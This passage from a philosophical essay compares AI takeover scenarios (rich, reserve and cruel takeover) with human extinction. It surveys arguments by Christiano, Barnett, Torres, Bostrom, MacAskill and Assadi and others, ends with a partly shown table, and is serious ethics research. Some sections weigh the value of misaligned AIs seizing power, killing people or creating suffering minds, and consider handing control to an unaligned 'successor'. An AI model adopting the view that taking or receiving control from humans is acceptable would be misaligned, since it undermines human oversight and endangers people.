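Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was much less certain in a 2018 essay. If forced to guess, he would say the flourishing of unaligned AIs recovers about 25% of the expected value we lose by building them, but he thought further reflection could lower that figure to 0% or raise it above 90%. If an aligned AI would give us a future worth 70, and an empty future is worth 0, then by his guess the future after a takeover would be worth 17.5.

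He asks which unaligned AIs would be "good successors", meaning AIs he would rather hand control to than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. With the same figures, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, so a good successor has to be worth more than 63, far above the 17.5 he expects on average. He is mostly thinking about what happens to the rest of the universe, not to the people on Earth.

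Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. Christiano thinks these people are comparing AIs to children, when they could just as accurately compare them to corporations. A future in which an automated PepsiCo spreads through space, maximising some strange variant of profit, might have moral value, but that is far from obvious. He also distinguishes whether an AI deserves our concern from whether we should want it to get its way. We shouldn't mistreat a conscious AI, but it doesn't follow that we should give it the universe. He worries that people will confuse the two, especially once companies can build AIs optimised to seem sympathetic.

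His argument that good successors exist starts from the golden rule. If we should treat aliens as we would want them to treat us, perhaps we should sometimes hand over control to an alien mind rather than gamble with everyone's future. He develops this into a thought experiment that he calls insane. We simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, show its members the real world, and give them control. If every civilisation did the same, each would give up its own home and receive another inside somebody else's simulation, and all would avoid the 10% risk of extinction.

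Selfish civilisations would exploit the scheme by accepting new homes while keeping their old ones. Christiano proposes testing the simulated people first and handing over only to those who would have made the same offer to others. He sees many difficulties with the plan, which is also far too expensive as a way of building AI. He concludes that an AI with a history like ours is especially likely to be a good successor, since moral value probably doesn't depend on details such as whether its planet was 10% smaller.

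The thought experiment gives some support to the possibility of RICH TAKEOVER, but less than it seems to. The simulated civilisation would hardly count as misaligned AI under the definition used here, because its makers would have examined and endorsed its goals, which no one has done for an AI that seizes power. Christiano strongly prefers aligned AI, which would give us more time to think before making an irreversible choice, and treats a good but unaligned successor as a plausible second-best plan.

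### Barnett's comparison with human preferences

Barnett is more favourable to unaligned AIs, at least under total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. He argues that fulfilling an AI's goals can have value even if the goals look arbitrary. A conscious AI might get real satisfaction from a paperclip, just as a human may from a luxury watch. On the version of utilitarianism that counts satisfied preferences, the AI may not need to be conscious for fulfilling its goals to have value.

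Barnett compares a takeover with the future that people would actually choose if AIs did what they wanted. Few people are total utilitarians, and most show no strong wish to add happy beings to the universe for their own sake. Humans create other conscious creatures mostly for use, chiefly as food. Many people want to leave nature alone even where animals suffer or where the land could support enormous numbers of happy minds. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on consumption for themselves and their families. Whether the AIs that produced those goods were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious AIs were cheaper, and the same would be true after a takeover.

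Barnett also thinks training on human writing may give AIs some of our moral concepts, though he grants that they could learn these concepts without sharing our preferences. He concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain in total utilitarian terms and may be close to neutral. He still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people who died, and he regards alignment as clearly beneficial on views that give special weight to existing people or to the human species.

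"Close to neutral" means that the futures under human control and after a takeover would be about equally good, but not necessarily good. If both scored 12 on our scale, Barnett would be right about the comparison, but both futures would fall far short of what was possible.

A critic who replied to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expected most future beings to come from something other than economic production, and people who reflected carefully to become more altruistic. This is a serious problem for Barnett. Suppose resources deliberately devoted to good lives yield 100 times as much value as resources devoted to ordinary consumption. If 1% of human resources went to good lives, that 1% would contribute slightly more value than the other 99%. The lack of a utilitarian majority would then hardly matter, as long as a few people were utilitarians and kept their share of resources.

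The same arithmetic would favour AIs if a few of them cared about creating good lives, and Barnett thinks conscious AIs may well care about experience. Christiano explicitly assumes the contrary. In the discussion of his essay, he wrote that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences, and that other goals probably wouldn't produce a morally relevant amount of good experience as a side effect, because nobody would be optimising for it. They therefore disagree more about what AIs would want than about whether they would be conscious. The critic conceded that none of the points in the reply made a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

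### Futures worse than nothing

An AI that is merely indifferent to suffering could produce a bad future if it can get useful work out of beings that suffer. Writers on risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) point out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. A superintelligence that builds robots or smaller programs to work for it might give them something like pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. Humans evolved empathy because they lived among others. An AI without rivals would have no such reason to develop it, and might run vast numbers of suffering workers.

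Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly expect that a misaligned AI would probably colonise space and might create many digital minds as tools, and that it would be unlikely to care about their welfare. They think people with nearly any moral view would prefer space settlement guided by human values, even those who are pessimistic about the future.

How bad this could be depends on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could easily create huge amounts of suffering by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, there may be much less of it. Pain also may not be the best way to direct a machine, since an engineer can start afresh, whereas evolution had to modify what already existed. The argument shows that CRUEL TAKEOVER is possible without malice, but not that it is likely.

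Happiness could also arise by accident, since pleasure guides behaviour too. Christiano's point about side effects applies to both happiness and suffering, so an AI that doesn't optimise for welfare may produce relatively little of either. Expecting the remaining value to be well below zero requires either a reason to think that useful minds would suffer more than they enjoyed themselves, or a moral view that gives suffering extra weight.

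### Humans who survive

Human survival adds value only if people's lives are good, and it can subtract value if their lives are bad. An AI whose only goal was to preserve our species might keep people unconscious in sealed containers, since that could be safer than letting them move around. It might also keep them alive in endless misery. Neither outcome would be better than a takeover that left no survivors.

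Better terms could give humans many stars but only a small fraction of the galaxy. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. If an AI left us one in every ten thousand, we would have at least ten million, enough for a civilisation far larger than ours. Yet if value grows in proportion to resources, even perfect use of those stars would yield only a ten-thousandth of the value the galaxy could support. RESERVE TAKEOVER can therefore be far better than death for everyone now alive while leaving the total value of the future almost unchanged.

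This depends on the assumption that value keeps growing with resources. If a flourishing human civilisation has a special worth that a million copies would not multiply, a reserve of ten million free star systems might secure much of what matters. But that worth might be missing if people in the reserve couldn't choose how to live, however many stars they had.

### What an expanding AI would displace

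*Not all x-risk is the same* calls a catastrophe "human-bounded" if it kills every human but leaves some life on Earth. It contrasts such catastrophes with unbounded ones, such as one caused by a misaligned AI that could also deprive species elsewhere of their future. Unlike an asteroid, a misaligned AI can follow life to other stars. On Earth, an AI that used nearly all the available energy would leave too little for another intelligent species to evolve, and in space it would have reason to keep what it had taken.

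Counting the value aliens would create can reverse the ranking of the two catastrophes. In the earlier example, humanity's future is worth 40, and aliens would get 10 from our share of the stars if we went extinct. Suppose an AI takes over, keeps the aliens out and creates a future worth 5. If we ignore the aliens, takeover is slightly better than extinction, because it leaves 5 rather than 0. Including them makes extinction better, because it leaves 10. Extinction then loses 30 points and takeover loses 35, about 117% of the benchmark in Greaves's formula. EMPTY TAKEOVER and ASTEROID no longer tie either, because aliens could still create value after the asteroid.

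*Not all x-risk is the same* estimates that preventing unbounded AI risk is about three times as important, per unit of probability, as preventing other existential risks, though it stresses that the numbers are very uncertain. For that ratio to hold, the other disasters would have to leave about two-thirds of the value that the AI would destroy. The earlier guesses for PANDEMIC, a 30% chance of a successor half as good as us, leave only 15%, which would make preventing the AI catastrophe about 1.2 times as important (1/0.85). To get a factor of three, we have to be confident both that somebody will replace us and that they will do well.

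Displacement may also be incomplete. An AI from Earth could eventually meet aliens or their machines, and *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* leaves open whether they would cooperate or fight. If the AI won a war, it could take stars that humanity would never have reached, and the loss could exceed the value of humanity's future. If it traded peacefully, some of humanity's share might still go to beings with better aims.

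How bad it is for an AI to displace others depends on how the AI compares with those it keeps out. Soares gives aliens with superintelligence a nearly even chance of doing better than "meh" and a misaligned AI almost no chance, so on his odds it would be better to leave the stars to the aliens. Someone who shares Barnett's opinion of AIs would see less reason to prefer the aliens, whose goals we know even less about.

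## Moral views that rank the two outcomes differently

People who agree about what an AI would build after a takeover, who would live there and how those beings would feel can still disagree about whether the takeover would be worse than human extinction from an asteroid strike. Their answers depend largely on whether they think extinction is bad because people die or because it prevents everything that would have happened afterwards.

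In a 2025 article for bioethicists on extinction caused by artificial superintelligence, Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which people die out, from Being Extinct, the lasting state in which there are no people. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only insofar as Going Extinct causes suffering or cuts lives short. (The name does not refer to AI takeover.) On "further-loss views", Being Extinct is a separate loss, and often a much greater one. "Pro-extinctionists" think Being Extinct would be better than humanity continuing to exist, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

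In one of Torres's scenarios, a superintelligence uses no violence but persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and our species dies out over about 120 years. If it used good arguments and no coercion, equivalence theorists would presumably not object. Further-loss theorists would consider the outcome an enormous tragedy, and most pro-extinctionists would be delighted. If the superintelligence instead killed everyone with drones and engineered diseases, nearly everyone in all three camps would condemn the killing, but they would still disagree about the absence of humans afterward. Torres, with some qualifications, holds an equivalence view and wants to prevent such catastrophes because of the suffering and death they would cause.

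These three positions don't settle how takeover compares with extinction. Torres sets aside any superintelligence that would itself be morally valuable, which excludes many versions of RICH TAKEOVER. Humans also die out in every scenario Torres considers, which excludes RESERVE TAKEOVER. Ranking those cases against ASTEROID requires more specific theories of what is good.

### Totalism

According to totalism, the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. ASTEROID adds nothing to that sum after the impact. RICH TAKEOVER is therefore far better than ASTEROID, and CRUEL TAKEOVER is far worse.

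On a totalist view, the deaths hardly affect the ranking. If eight billion people each lose 40 years, the loss is about 3 × 10^11 years of life, a tiny fraction of the 10^54 years that Bostrom thinks the reachable universe might support. A totalist can be as horrified by the deaths as anyone else and still conclude that what the AI does later matters vastly more.

To rank RESERVE TAKEOVER against ASTEROID, a totalist has to know whether the AI's civilisation outside the reserve contains more happiness than suffering. A billion people living well in the reserve for a billion years would have 10^18 years of life, about three million times as many as everyone now alive has left. That alone would make the takeover much better than ASTEROID. But that total is tiny on the cosmic scale, so a little net suffering among the machines outside the reserve could outweigh the captives' happiness.

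### People who exist anyway

On person-affecting views, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects people who exist, or will exist, whatever we choose. In the simplest version, creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. RICH TAKEOVER is then about as bad as ASTEROID, because everyone alive dies in both and the good lives that follow add no value. Any difference comes from how people die. Torres argues that knowing the whole species is about to end could cause a despair that ordinary disasters don't. An asteroid that astronomers had tracked for months might therefore be worse than an AI that killed everyone without warning.

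RESERVE TAKEOVER is much better than ASTEROID on these views, provided that most people survive and are treated decently. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an informal post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives rough guesses of a 25% chance of human extinction after a takeover and, if humans do not go extinct, an average of 35% of people killed. The expected share of people killed is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half. The main reason for hope is that keeping us alive would probably take less than a billionth of an expanding AI's eventual resources, so even a very slight wish to do so might be enough. But the AI might still kill many people to seize power, and one commenter thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would care about us even a little.

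The post expresses doubt that these numbers should affect what most people do. On typical worldviews, it shouldn't matter much whether a takeover kills 25% of people or 90%, since humanity loses control of the future either way. But hardly anything matters more than the death toll on a person-affecting view. If everyone has 40 years left, the average person loses 10 years in the first takeover and 36 in the second, compared with 40 in ASTEROID.

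The treatment of survivors could matter even more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He supposes that superintelligence could keep our death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds, giving us a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it now would then raise our life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 we could otherwise expect.

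Bostrom's calculation concerns a successful launch, but the same arithmetic can apply to a takeover. If a misaligned AI killed half of us and gave the other half 1,400 years each, the average would be 700 years. By a simple count of years, existing people would do better under this takeover than if nobody had built the AI. I doubt many people would accept that. Part of the problem is that the simple count values every extra year equally. As Bostrom observes, few of us would toss a coin to decide between doubling our remaining years and dying at once, so he also models people for whom each extra year is worth less than the one before. This change makes them more cautious, but it doesn't address the objection to killing some people for the benefit of others.

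On the simplest person-affecting view, CRUEL TAKEOVER is worse than ASTEROID if people now alive are among the victims, but the two are equally bad if all the victims are new minds. The second conclusion is very hard to believe, so many defenders of the view adopt an asymmetry, on which it is bad to create a miserable being but not good to create a happy one. This makes CRUEL TAKEOVER worse than ASTEROID no matter who suffers, but it also counts against RICH TAKEOVER if even a few of the new lives are miserable.

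### Extra weight for suffering

People who think that preventing suffering matters more than creating an equal amount of happiness are the most likely to prefer extinction to takeover. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) calls Bostrom's 2002 definition "unfortunate" because it puts vast suffering in the same category as mere extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that risks of astronomical suffering are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that people with many different values have an interest in preventing them.

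How RICH TAKEOVER compares with ASTEROID depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Suppose the AI's civilisation contains 99 units of happiness and one of suffering. Someone who weighs them equally values it at 98. Someone who thinks that one unit of suffering cancels 200 units of happiness values it at 99 − 200 = −101, and so prefers ASTEROID. The strictest version of this view gives happiness no weight, so even a comfortable reserve is worse than ASTEROID, because its inhabitants will sometimes suffer.

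A large future can contain enormous suffering and still be overwhelmingly happy. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. Hardly anyone would call this an existential catastrophe, because there are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, yet it contains vastly more misery than Earth has ever contained.

*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* distinguishes takeover from other existential risks for this reason. Nuclear war or an engineered disease would set technology back, perhaps permanently, whereas a superintelligence would advance it as far as possible and probably spread through space. There it might create suffering minds whenever they were useful to it. On these views, CRUEL TAKEOVER is by far the worst of the four cases, and a takeover by an indifferent AI may also be worse than extinction.

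An AI with nearly the right goals could be worse still. If its makers wanted as many happy minds as possible but specified happiness badly, the AI might fill galaxies with often miserable minds. An AI that wanted paperclips would have less reason to create minds. For someone who gives suffering extra weight, a takeover isn't necessarily less bad when the AI's goals are closer to ours.

The same post argues that people with these values still should not increase extinction risk and should look for ways to reduce suffering that others can support, since most people want humanity to continue.

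### Humanity for its own sake

Other people value humanity, or things that only humans have made or begun, for reasons besides their contribution to total wellbeing. Torres collects several views of this kind. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last, so we have reason to mourn the songs, jokes, friendships and family celebrations that would disappear with us. Others object that extinction would leave projects unfinished, such as finding a complete scientific theory of the universe or achieving world peace. Günther Anders, who wrote about the threat of nuclear war, thought that extinction would inflict a "second death" on everyone who had already died, because nobody would be left to remember them.

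ASTEROID destroys all of this. RESERVE TAKEOVER preserves some of it, but how much depends on what one values. Songs and family celebrations could continue on a reserve. World peace might even be easier to achieve there, though peace imposed by an AI is hardly what people had in mind. Science might also continue, but people would be working on problems the AI had solved long ago. If self-government is the human achievement that matters most, RESERVE TAKEOVER is nearly as great a loss as extinction.

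For someone who cares only about the human species, RICH TAKEOVER is as bad as ASTEROID, however happy our replacements are. For someone who cares about human projects, RICH TAKEOVER is better if the new beings continue them. They might finish our physics, perform our music and remember our dead, which would at least spare us Anders's second death. Some people would find it insulting for our killers' descendants to inherit these projects, and would prefer that nobody did.

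If only the survival of the species mattered, CRUEL TAKEOVER would be better than ASTEROID whenever the AI kept some humans alive to torment. Almost nobody would accept that, so people who value humanity for its own sake must also care how humans live.

The table compares each takeover with ASTEROID.

| View | RESERVE TAKEOVER | RICH TAKEOVER | CRUEL TAKEOVER | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
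| Totalism | Better, unless suffering outside the reserve outweighs it | Far better | Far worse | Net wellbeing in the AI's whole civilisation |
| Person-affecting | Much better if most people survive and live decently | About level | Worse if living people are among the victims; otherwise level, or worse given the asymmetry | How many living people die and how survivors fare |
| Extra weight for suffering | Worse on the strictest version | Worse if it contains too much suffering for its happiness to outweigh | Far worse | How much suffering the AI causes |
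| Humanity for its own sake | Better, unless self-government is what matters | Level, or better if the new beings continue human projects | Worse, unless bare survival is all that matters | Which human things continue |

### When extinction is a poor yardstick

These disagreements are a problem for any definition that measures catastrophes against extinction, as Greaves's formula does, because it picks out very bad events only if extinction is itself very bad. Greaves notes that some people dispute that extinction is very bad because they hold person-affecting views or give great weight to suffering. Others think humans harm other species so much that our early extinction would be an improvement even on a totalist view.

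The formula can fail whether or not one thinks death harms the person who dies. If someone holds an equivalence view and agrees with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies, then painless extinction involves no loss. The right-hand side of the formula is zero, and *any* loss, however small, counts as an existential catastrophe. If this person instead thinks death is bad because it deprives people of years of life, then a war that painlessly killed 99% of us would cause 99% of the loss that extinction would, and the great difference Parfit saw between this war and one that kills everyone would almost disappear. The war would count as an existential catastrophe even at α = 90%, and even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century, unless we also required the loss to be permanent.

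People who reject the yardstick may still want a concept of existential catastrophe. Greaves expects them to count at least some of the usual examples, such as a permanent world dictatorship. She doesn't specify a replacement yardstick because it depends on why they don't think extinction is very bad. If the reason is our treatment of animals, they could measure catastrophes against the intrinsic value of human lives alone. Someone who gives suffering extra weight might use the difference in value between an empty universe and CRUEL TAKEOVER. By that yardstick, a takeover could be an existential catastrophe even though extinction would not be.

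### Whose values define the category

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential risk by lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". They call this value system the techno-utopian approach. It combines totalism, transhumanism (the belief that we should explore enhanced forms of life) and strong longtermism (the view that the far future can outweigh the present in our decisions). As evidence that this combination is unusual, they cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes total utilitarianism.

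Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes both extinction in a nuclear war next year and a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Many people would be happy to settle for the second outcome.

A good reply is that people can share an evaluative concept without sharing the values they use to apply it, just as people who disagree about justice can all use the word "injustice". Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition leaves "value" open in this way, and *Existential risks are not just about humanity* interprets humanity's potential as the potential to bring about or protect "whatever turns out to be of value". A totalist and a defender of person-affecting views can both use such a definition and reach different verdicts on RICH TAKEOVER. Greaves adds that a descriptive definition wouldn't remove the disagreement.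 People would agree about which events were existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they were, and she doesn't think this would clearly make discussion easier.

This answers only the word "invariably" in Cremer and Kemp's complaint. They accept that the more abstract definitions are neutral in theory, but they worry that somebody has to supply the values before anyone can list the risks or estimate their probability, and that an abstract definition can hide who supplied them. Ord hopes to make humanity safe first and work out what our potential is afterwards. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't tell which dystopias threaten our potential until we have some idea of what it is. Their objection seems right for RESERVE TAKEOVER, where people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether we have lost anything essential.

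Cremer and Kemp propose studying the causes and probability of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. This would make forecasts clearer, since observers would not have to agree on a theory of value to check whether people had died. But choosing which outcomes to count is also a value judgment. A researcher who studied only the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would group RICH TAKEOVER with ASTEROID and leave out RESERVE TAKEOVER and any CRUEL TAKEOVER that kept humans alive. For such cases, they suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. CRUEL TAKEOVER is an obvious candidate, because only rather extreme versions of the four views fail to rank it below extinction.

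## Whether one category for both hides differences that matter

On most moral views, CRUEL TAKEOVER is worse than ASTEROID, and on several, RESERVE TAKEOVER is better than ASTEROID. Putting all three in one category could still be harmless if the differences were too small to affect any decision. Suppose the future is worth 50 if we avoid every existential catastrophe, 0 after ASTEROID and 0.01 after a takeover. Someone choosing between projects could treat the two catastrophes as equally bad and almost never choose the wrong project. But if the future is worth 10 or −20 after a takeover, treating them as equally bad can lead to serious mistakes.

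Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He recommends it because he thinks every existential catastrophe would destroy an enormous amount of value. Even if we count only the 10^16 lives that the Earth could support, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected hundred million lives. With so much at stake, it hardly seems to matter which catastrophe we avoid, and turning one catastrophe into a milder one does not count as an improvement under the rule.

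A decade earlier, Bostrom had argued in *Astronomical Waste* that each year's delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of happy lives, but that utilitarians should still care more about safety than speed. By safety he meant the probability that settlement eventually happens. Taken literally, this definition could count an AI takeover as safe if the AI killed everyone and then settled space, but Bostrom was evidently thinking of settlement by people with good lives.

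Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as human extinction would. Any takeover that qualifies is therefore roughly as bad as extinction, but only because a takeover that leaves a much better future than extinction would doesn't qualify. The description also has no obvious place for a takeover that is much worse than extinction.

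In a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom wrote that the concept is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. It is less useful when many scenarios are about equally plausible and their value varies continuously. He called extinction "quite dichotomous". That is easy to accept for extinction but harder for takeover, which could leave anything from a thriving civilisation to a galaxy filled with suffering.

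### Dichotomy

MacAskill and Guive Assadi turn Bostrom's condition into a precise claim, which they call Dichotomy. It concerns the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, that difference has two clusters of possible values, one at or near zero and one at some very high value, with little probability in between, and nothing we do can move the future outside these clusters.

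MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions to get from Dichotomy to maxipok. The first is that we can meaningfully change the total probability of the bad cluster. The second is that moving a future within its cluster matters very little compared with moving it to the other one. They call these assumptions fairly innocuous and don't challenge them. But if takeover and extinction both belong to the bad cluster, the second assumption already implies that the difference between them is unimportant.

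They instead want to show that civilisations which avoid catastrophe can still be better or worse, so improving those civilisations may compete with preventing catastrophe as a priority. The three arguments they consider for Dichotomy also have implications for the bad cluster, but only one gives much support to treating takeover and extinction alike.

### Convergence

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi interpret this to mean, for example, that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while the rest escape. In an extreme version, almost every civilisation that survives reaches much the same outcome, perhaps because its members discover what is right and act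 on it.

An immortal dictator is a good counterexample to the extreme version. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change their mind. Forethought adds that the dictator could be an AI.

A subtler argument for convergence is that selfish wishes have limits. Someone who owns a galaxy would gain no further personal comfort from another star, but may still want more resources for doing good. Even people with only a faint concern for morality would then devote nearly all their resources to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes have no such limit. People might collect star systems as a hobby, and rivals who each want to be the richest could use up any amount of wealth. Moral wishes can also be misguided, and people might fill space with temples to their god.

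If every intelligent civilisation converged on good outcomes, an AI's civilisation would too. Even an AI that had killed everyone would eventually build something close to the best possible future, so ASTEROID would be far worse than any takeover. Convergence supports a single category only if human civilisations tend to converge on good outcomes and those run by misaligned AIs don't.

*Beyond Maxipok*, an essay that proposes a second goal alongside existential safety, comes close to this position. It argues that a great future requires many correct decisions, which anyone is unlikely to make by luck, so almost all great futures come from a process of reflection that makes good decisions systematically. Such a process would protect itself from corruption, but so would "a thoughtful paperclipper", which might reflect just as carefully and still produce a nearly worthless future.

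The essay sorts futures into great, fine, bad and hellish ones, plus "non-futures" such as extinction, whose value is close to zero. The fine and bad futures are also close to zero compared with the great and hellish ones, so on this view most takeovers are about as bad as extinction. The exceptions are takeovers that might lead to hellish futures, which extinction rules out. The essay considers these futures improbable but very bad.

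### Bounded value

Another argument for Dichotomy assumes a limit to how good a future can be. If the limit is low enough, most civilisations that survive in decent shape will come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, who are wonderfully happy, free to live almost as they like, and able to stay on Earth or leave. Few of us would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That suggests the utopia has a good part of the value a future can have.

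The view that value has an upper limit faces several objections. It implies that how much good we can do now depends on how much already exists elsewhere, so ancient societies and distant aliens affect what we should do today. And if the universe already contains a very large population, we can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, so someone who accepts the limit would act much like someone who doesn't.

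Their most important objection for comparing catastrophes is that badness seems to have no corresponding limit. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, even if a utopia ten times as large isn't ten times as good. We could in principle reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If someone used them all to cause as much suffering as possible, the result would be more than 10^22 times as far below zero as the common-sense utopia is above it. Even a tiny chance of that outcome would make human survival bad in expectation.

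If value has an upper limit, a single category for AI takeover and extinction is harder to defend. The common-sense utopia could fit in one solar system, so a generous version of RESERVE TAKEOVER might come close to that limit as long as the AI did no harm elsewhere. CRUEL TAKEOVER, meanwhile, could be astronomically worse than extinction.

### The extremity of the best

MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is the only good, for example, valorium is the kind of computation that generates pleasure most efficiently. Their third argument for Dichotomy is that valorium may be vastly better than nearly everything else we could expect people to produce. They count it as vastly better if other beneficial uses of resources would on average yield less than a thousandth as much value as near-best uses.

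This is the best argument for treating takeover and extinction alike. If a universe full of valorium is worth 100, an AI that used the same resources in typical beneficial ways would produce less than 0.1, which we could treat as zero for nearly all purposes.

They warn against supporting this view by arguing that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because it doesn't follow that almost all likely ones are. The same reasoning would imply that General Motors almost never produces a working car, since almost no possible arrangement of matter is one. The warning has less force for misaligned AI than for humans, because General Motors is trying to make working cars, while a misaligned AI may not be trying to make anything of value.

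The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the happiness of his epileptic episodes might be worth ten years of life. But our sense of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may behave similarly, which would make extreme pleasures rarer. The two patterns are compatible, since holding a newborn could be many times better than eating ice cream even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

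MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by years of neutral existence. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. But we may simply be unable to imagine that experience, because we didn't evolve to be happy, and MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic.

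Even if valorium is that good, some uses of resources have negative value. If the worst experiences are as bad as the best are good, a takeover that produced them would be far worse than extinction.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi reject Dichotomy for two general reasons. Different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might use their share well. Star systems may also be easy to defend, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances and hit precise targets. Defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. The original shares could then last indefinitely, and the value of the future could be almost any fraction of the maximum.

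Humans and AIs could also divide space between them. If humans kept 30% of the reachable stars, used them well, and got no benefit from the AI's use of the rest, the future would retain about 30% of its value. This outcome would fall between the two clusters, even though humans would have lost most of the universe to a misaligned AI. *Beyond Maxipok* argues that divided outcomes are less likely because groups can trade.

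Division among enough groups could also make futures more alike. If a thousand groups each had an independent 10% chance of using an equal share well, nearly every future would achieve between 7% and 13% of the maximum. Avoiding extinction before the division would then matter more than the details of any one group. But with only one AI and one human bloc, the outcomes would not average out this way.

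Their other objection is that nobody knows whether value has a limit, how good valorium is, or whether civilisations converge. Averaging over these possibilities combines a two-cluster distribution with several smoother ones, so the result does not have two sharp clusters.

MacAskill and Assadi concede that if the best futures are far better when Dichotomy is true, the views that support it could dominate the probability-weighted average even if they are improbable. For example, someone might be 90% confident that the best uses of resources are 10 times as good as typical ones, 9% confident that they are 1,000 times as good, and 1% confident that they are 100,000 times as good. These views contribute 9, 90 and 1,000 to the average, so the least likely one dominates. But a view with a factor of ten billion would dominate all of them, and there is no obvious limit to the factors one should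 consider. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to distrust the method rather than as support for Dichotomy.

AI takeover and extinction can have similar expected values even though takeover offers many more opportunities to make things better or worse. Suppose a takeover has an 80% chance of leaving a future with a value of 0, a 15% chance of 40 and a 5% chance of −60. Its expected value is 6 − 3 = 3, not far from extinction's 0. But reducing the chance of the worst result from 5% to 4%, with 0 as the alternative, would add 0.6 points.

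### Strong World Government

To compare reducing existential risk with improving the future in other ways, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. For an action x, Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and Kx is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for a baseline b in which we waste our time or money. The gain from the action is

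ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Existential impact is the part of an action's overall gain that comes from making catastrophe less likely, and trajectory impact is the part that comes from making the future better if no catastrophe occurs. Stated precisely, maxipok is the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall gain might need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

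In their counterexample, the earlier Strong World Government case, a permanent world government eliminates a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the whole future 5% less valuable. If we ignore other risks, its existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × Kb, a gain of 1% of Kb. Its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95Kb − Kb), a loss of 5%. The net effect is a 4% loss, yet anyone who follows maxipok has to support the government. The risk of extinction would have to be 5% for the gain to equal the loss.

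### Differences after a catastrophe

The formula has no term for what happens after a catastrophe. It assumes that the future then has an expected value of zero, whatever action we chose. MacAskill and Assadi adopt this assumption for simplicity and rightly point out that the choice of zero is arbitrary. If every catastrophe left a future worth 10, we could subtract 10 from the value of every future without changing how our actions compare. But if our actions affect *how much* value a catastrophe leaves, no choice of zero point will remove the differences between them.

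We can restore the missing quantity by writing Rx for the residual value if a catastrophe happens after action x, and Rb for the same quantity at the baseline. The expected value after x is then PxKx + (1 − Px)Rx. Subtracting the equivalent expression for b and rearranging gives

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)(Kb − Rb) + Px(Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px)(Rx − Rb)

The term for preventing catastrophe now depends on how much better a good future is than the catastrophe, rather than how much better it is than zero. The new last term covers actions that make catastrophes less bad or replace one kind with another, which we would miss if we tracked only the total probability of catastrophe. In Strong World Government, this term is zero because Px is 1 and no catastrophe remains to be improved.

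An example shows how much this can matter. The baseline has an 80% chance of a future worth 50 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, split equally between total extinction and AI takeover. Either catastrophe leaves a future worth 0. The table compares three projects, none of which changes the value of a future without catastrophe.

| Project | Chance of catastrophe | Average residual value | Gain by the original formula | Gain with the new term |
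|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent some catastrophes | 19% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Make takeovers leave 10 instead of 0 | 20% | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
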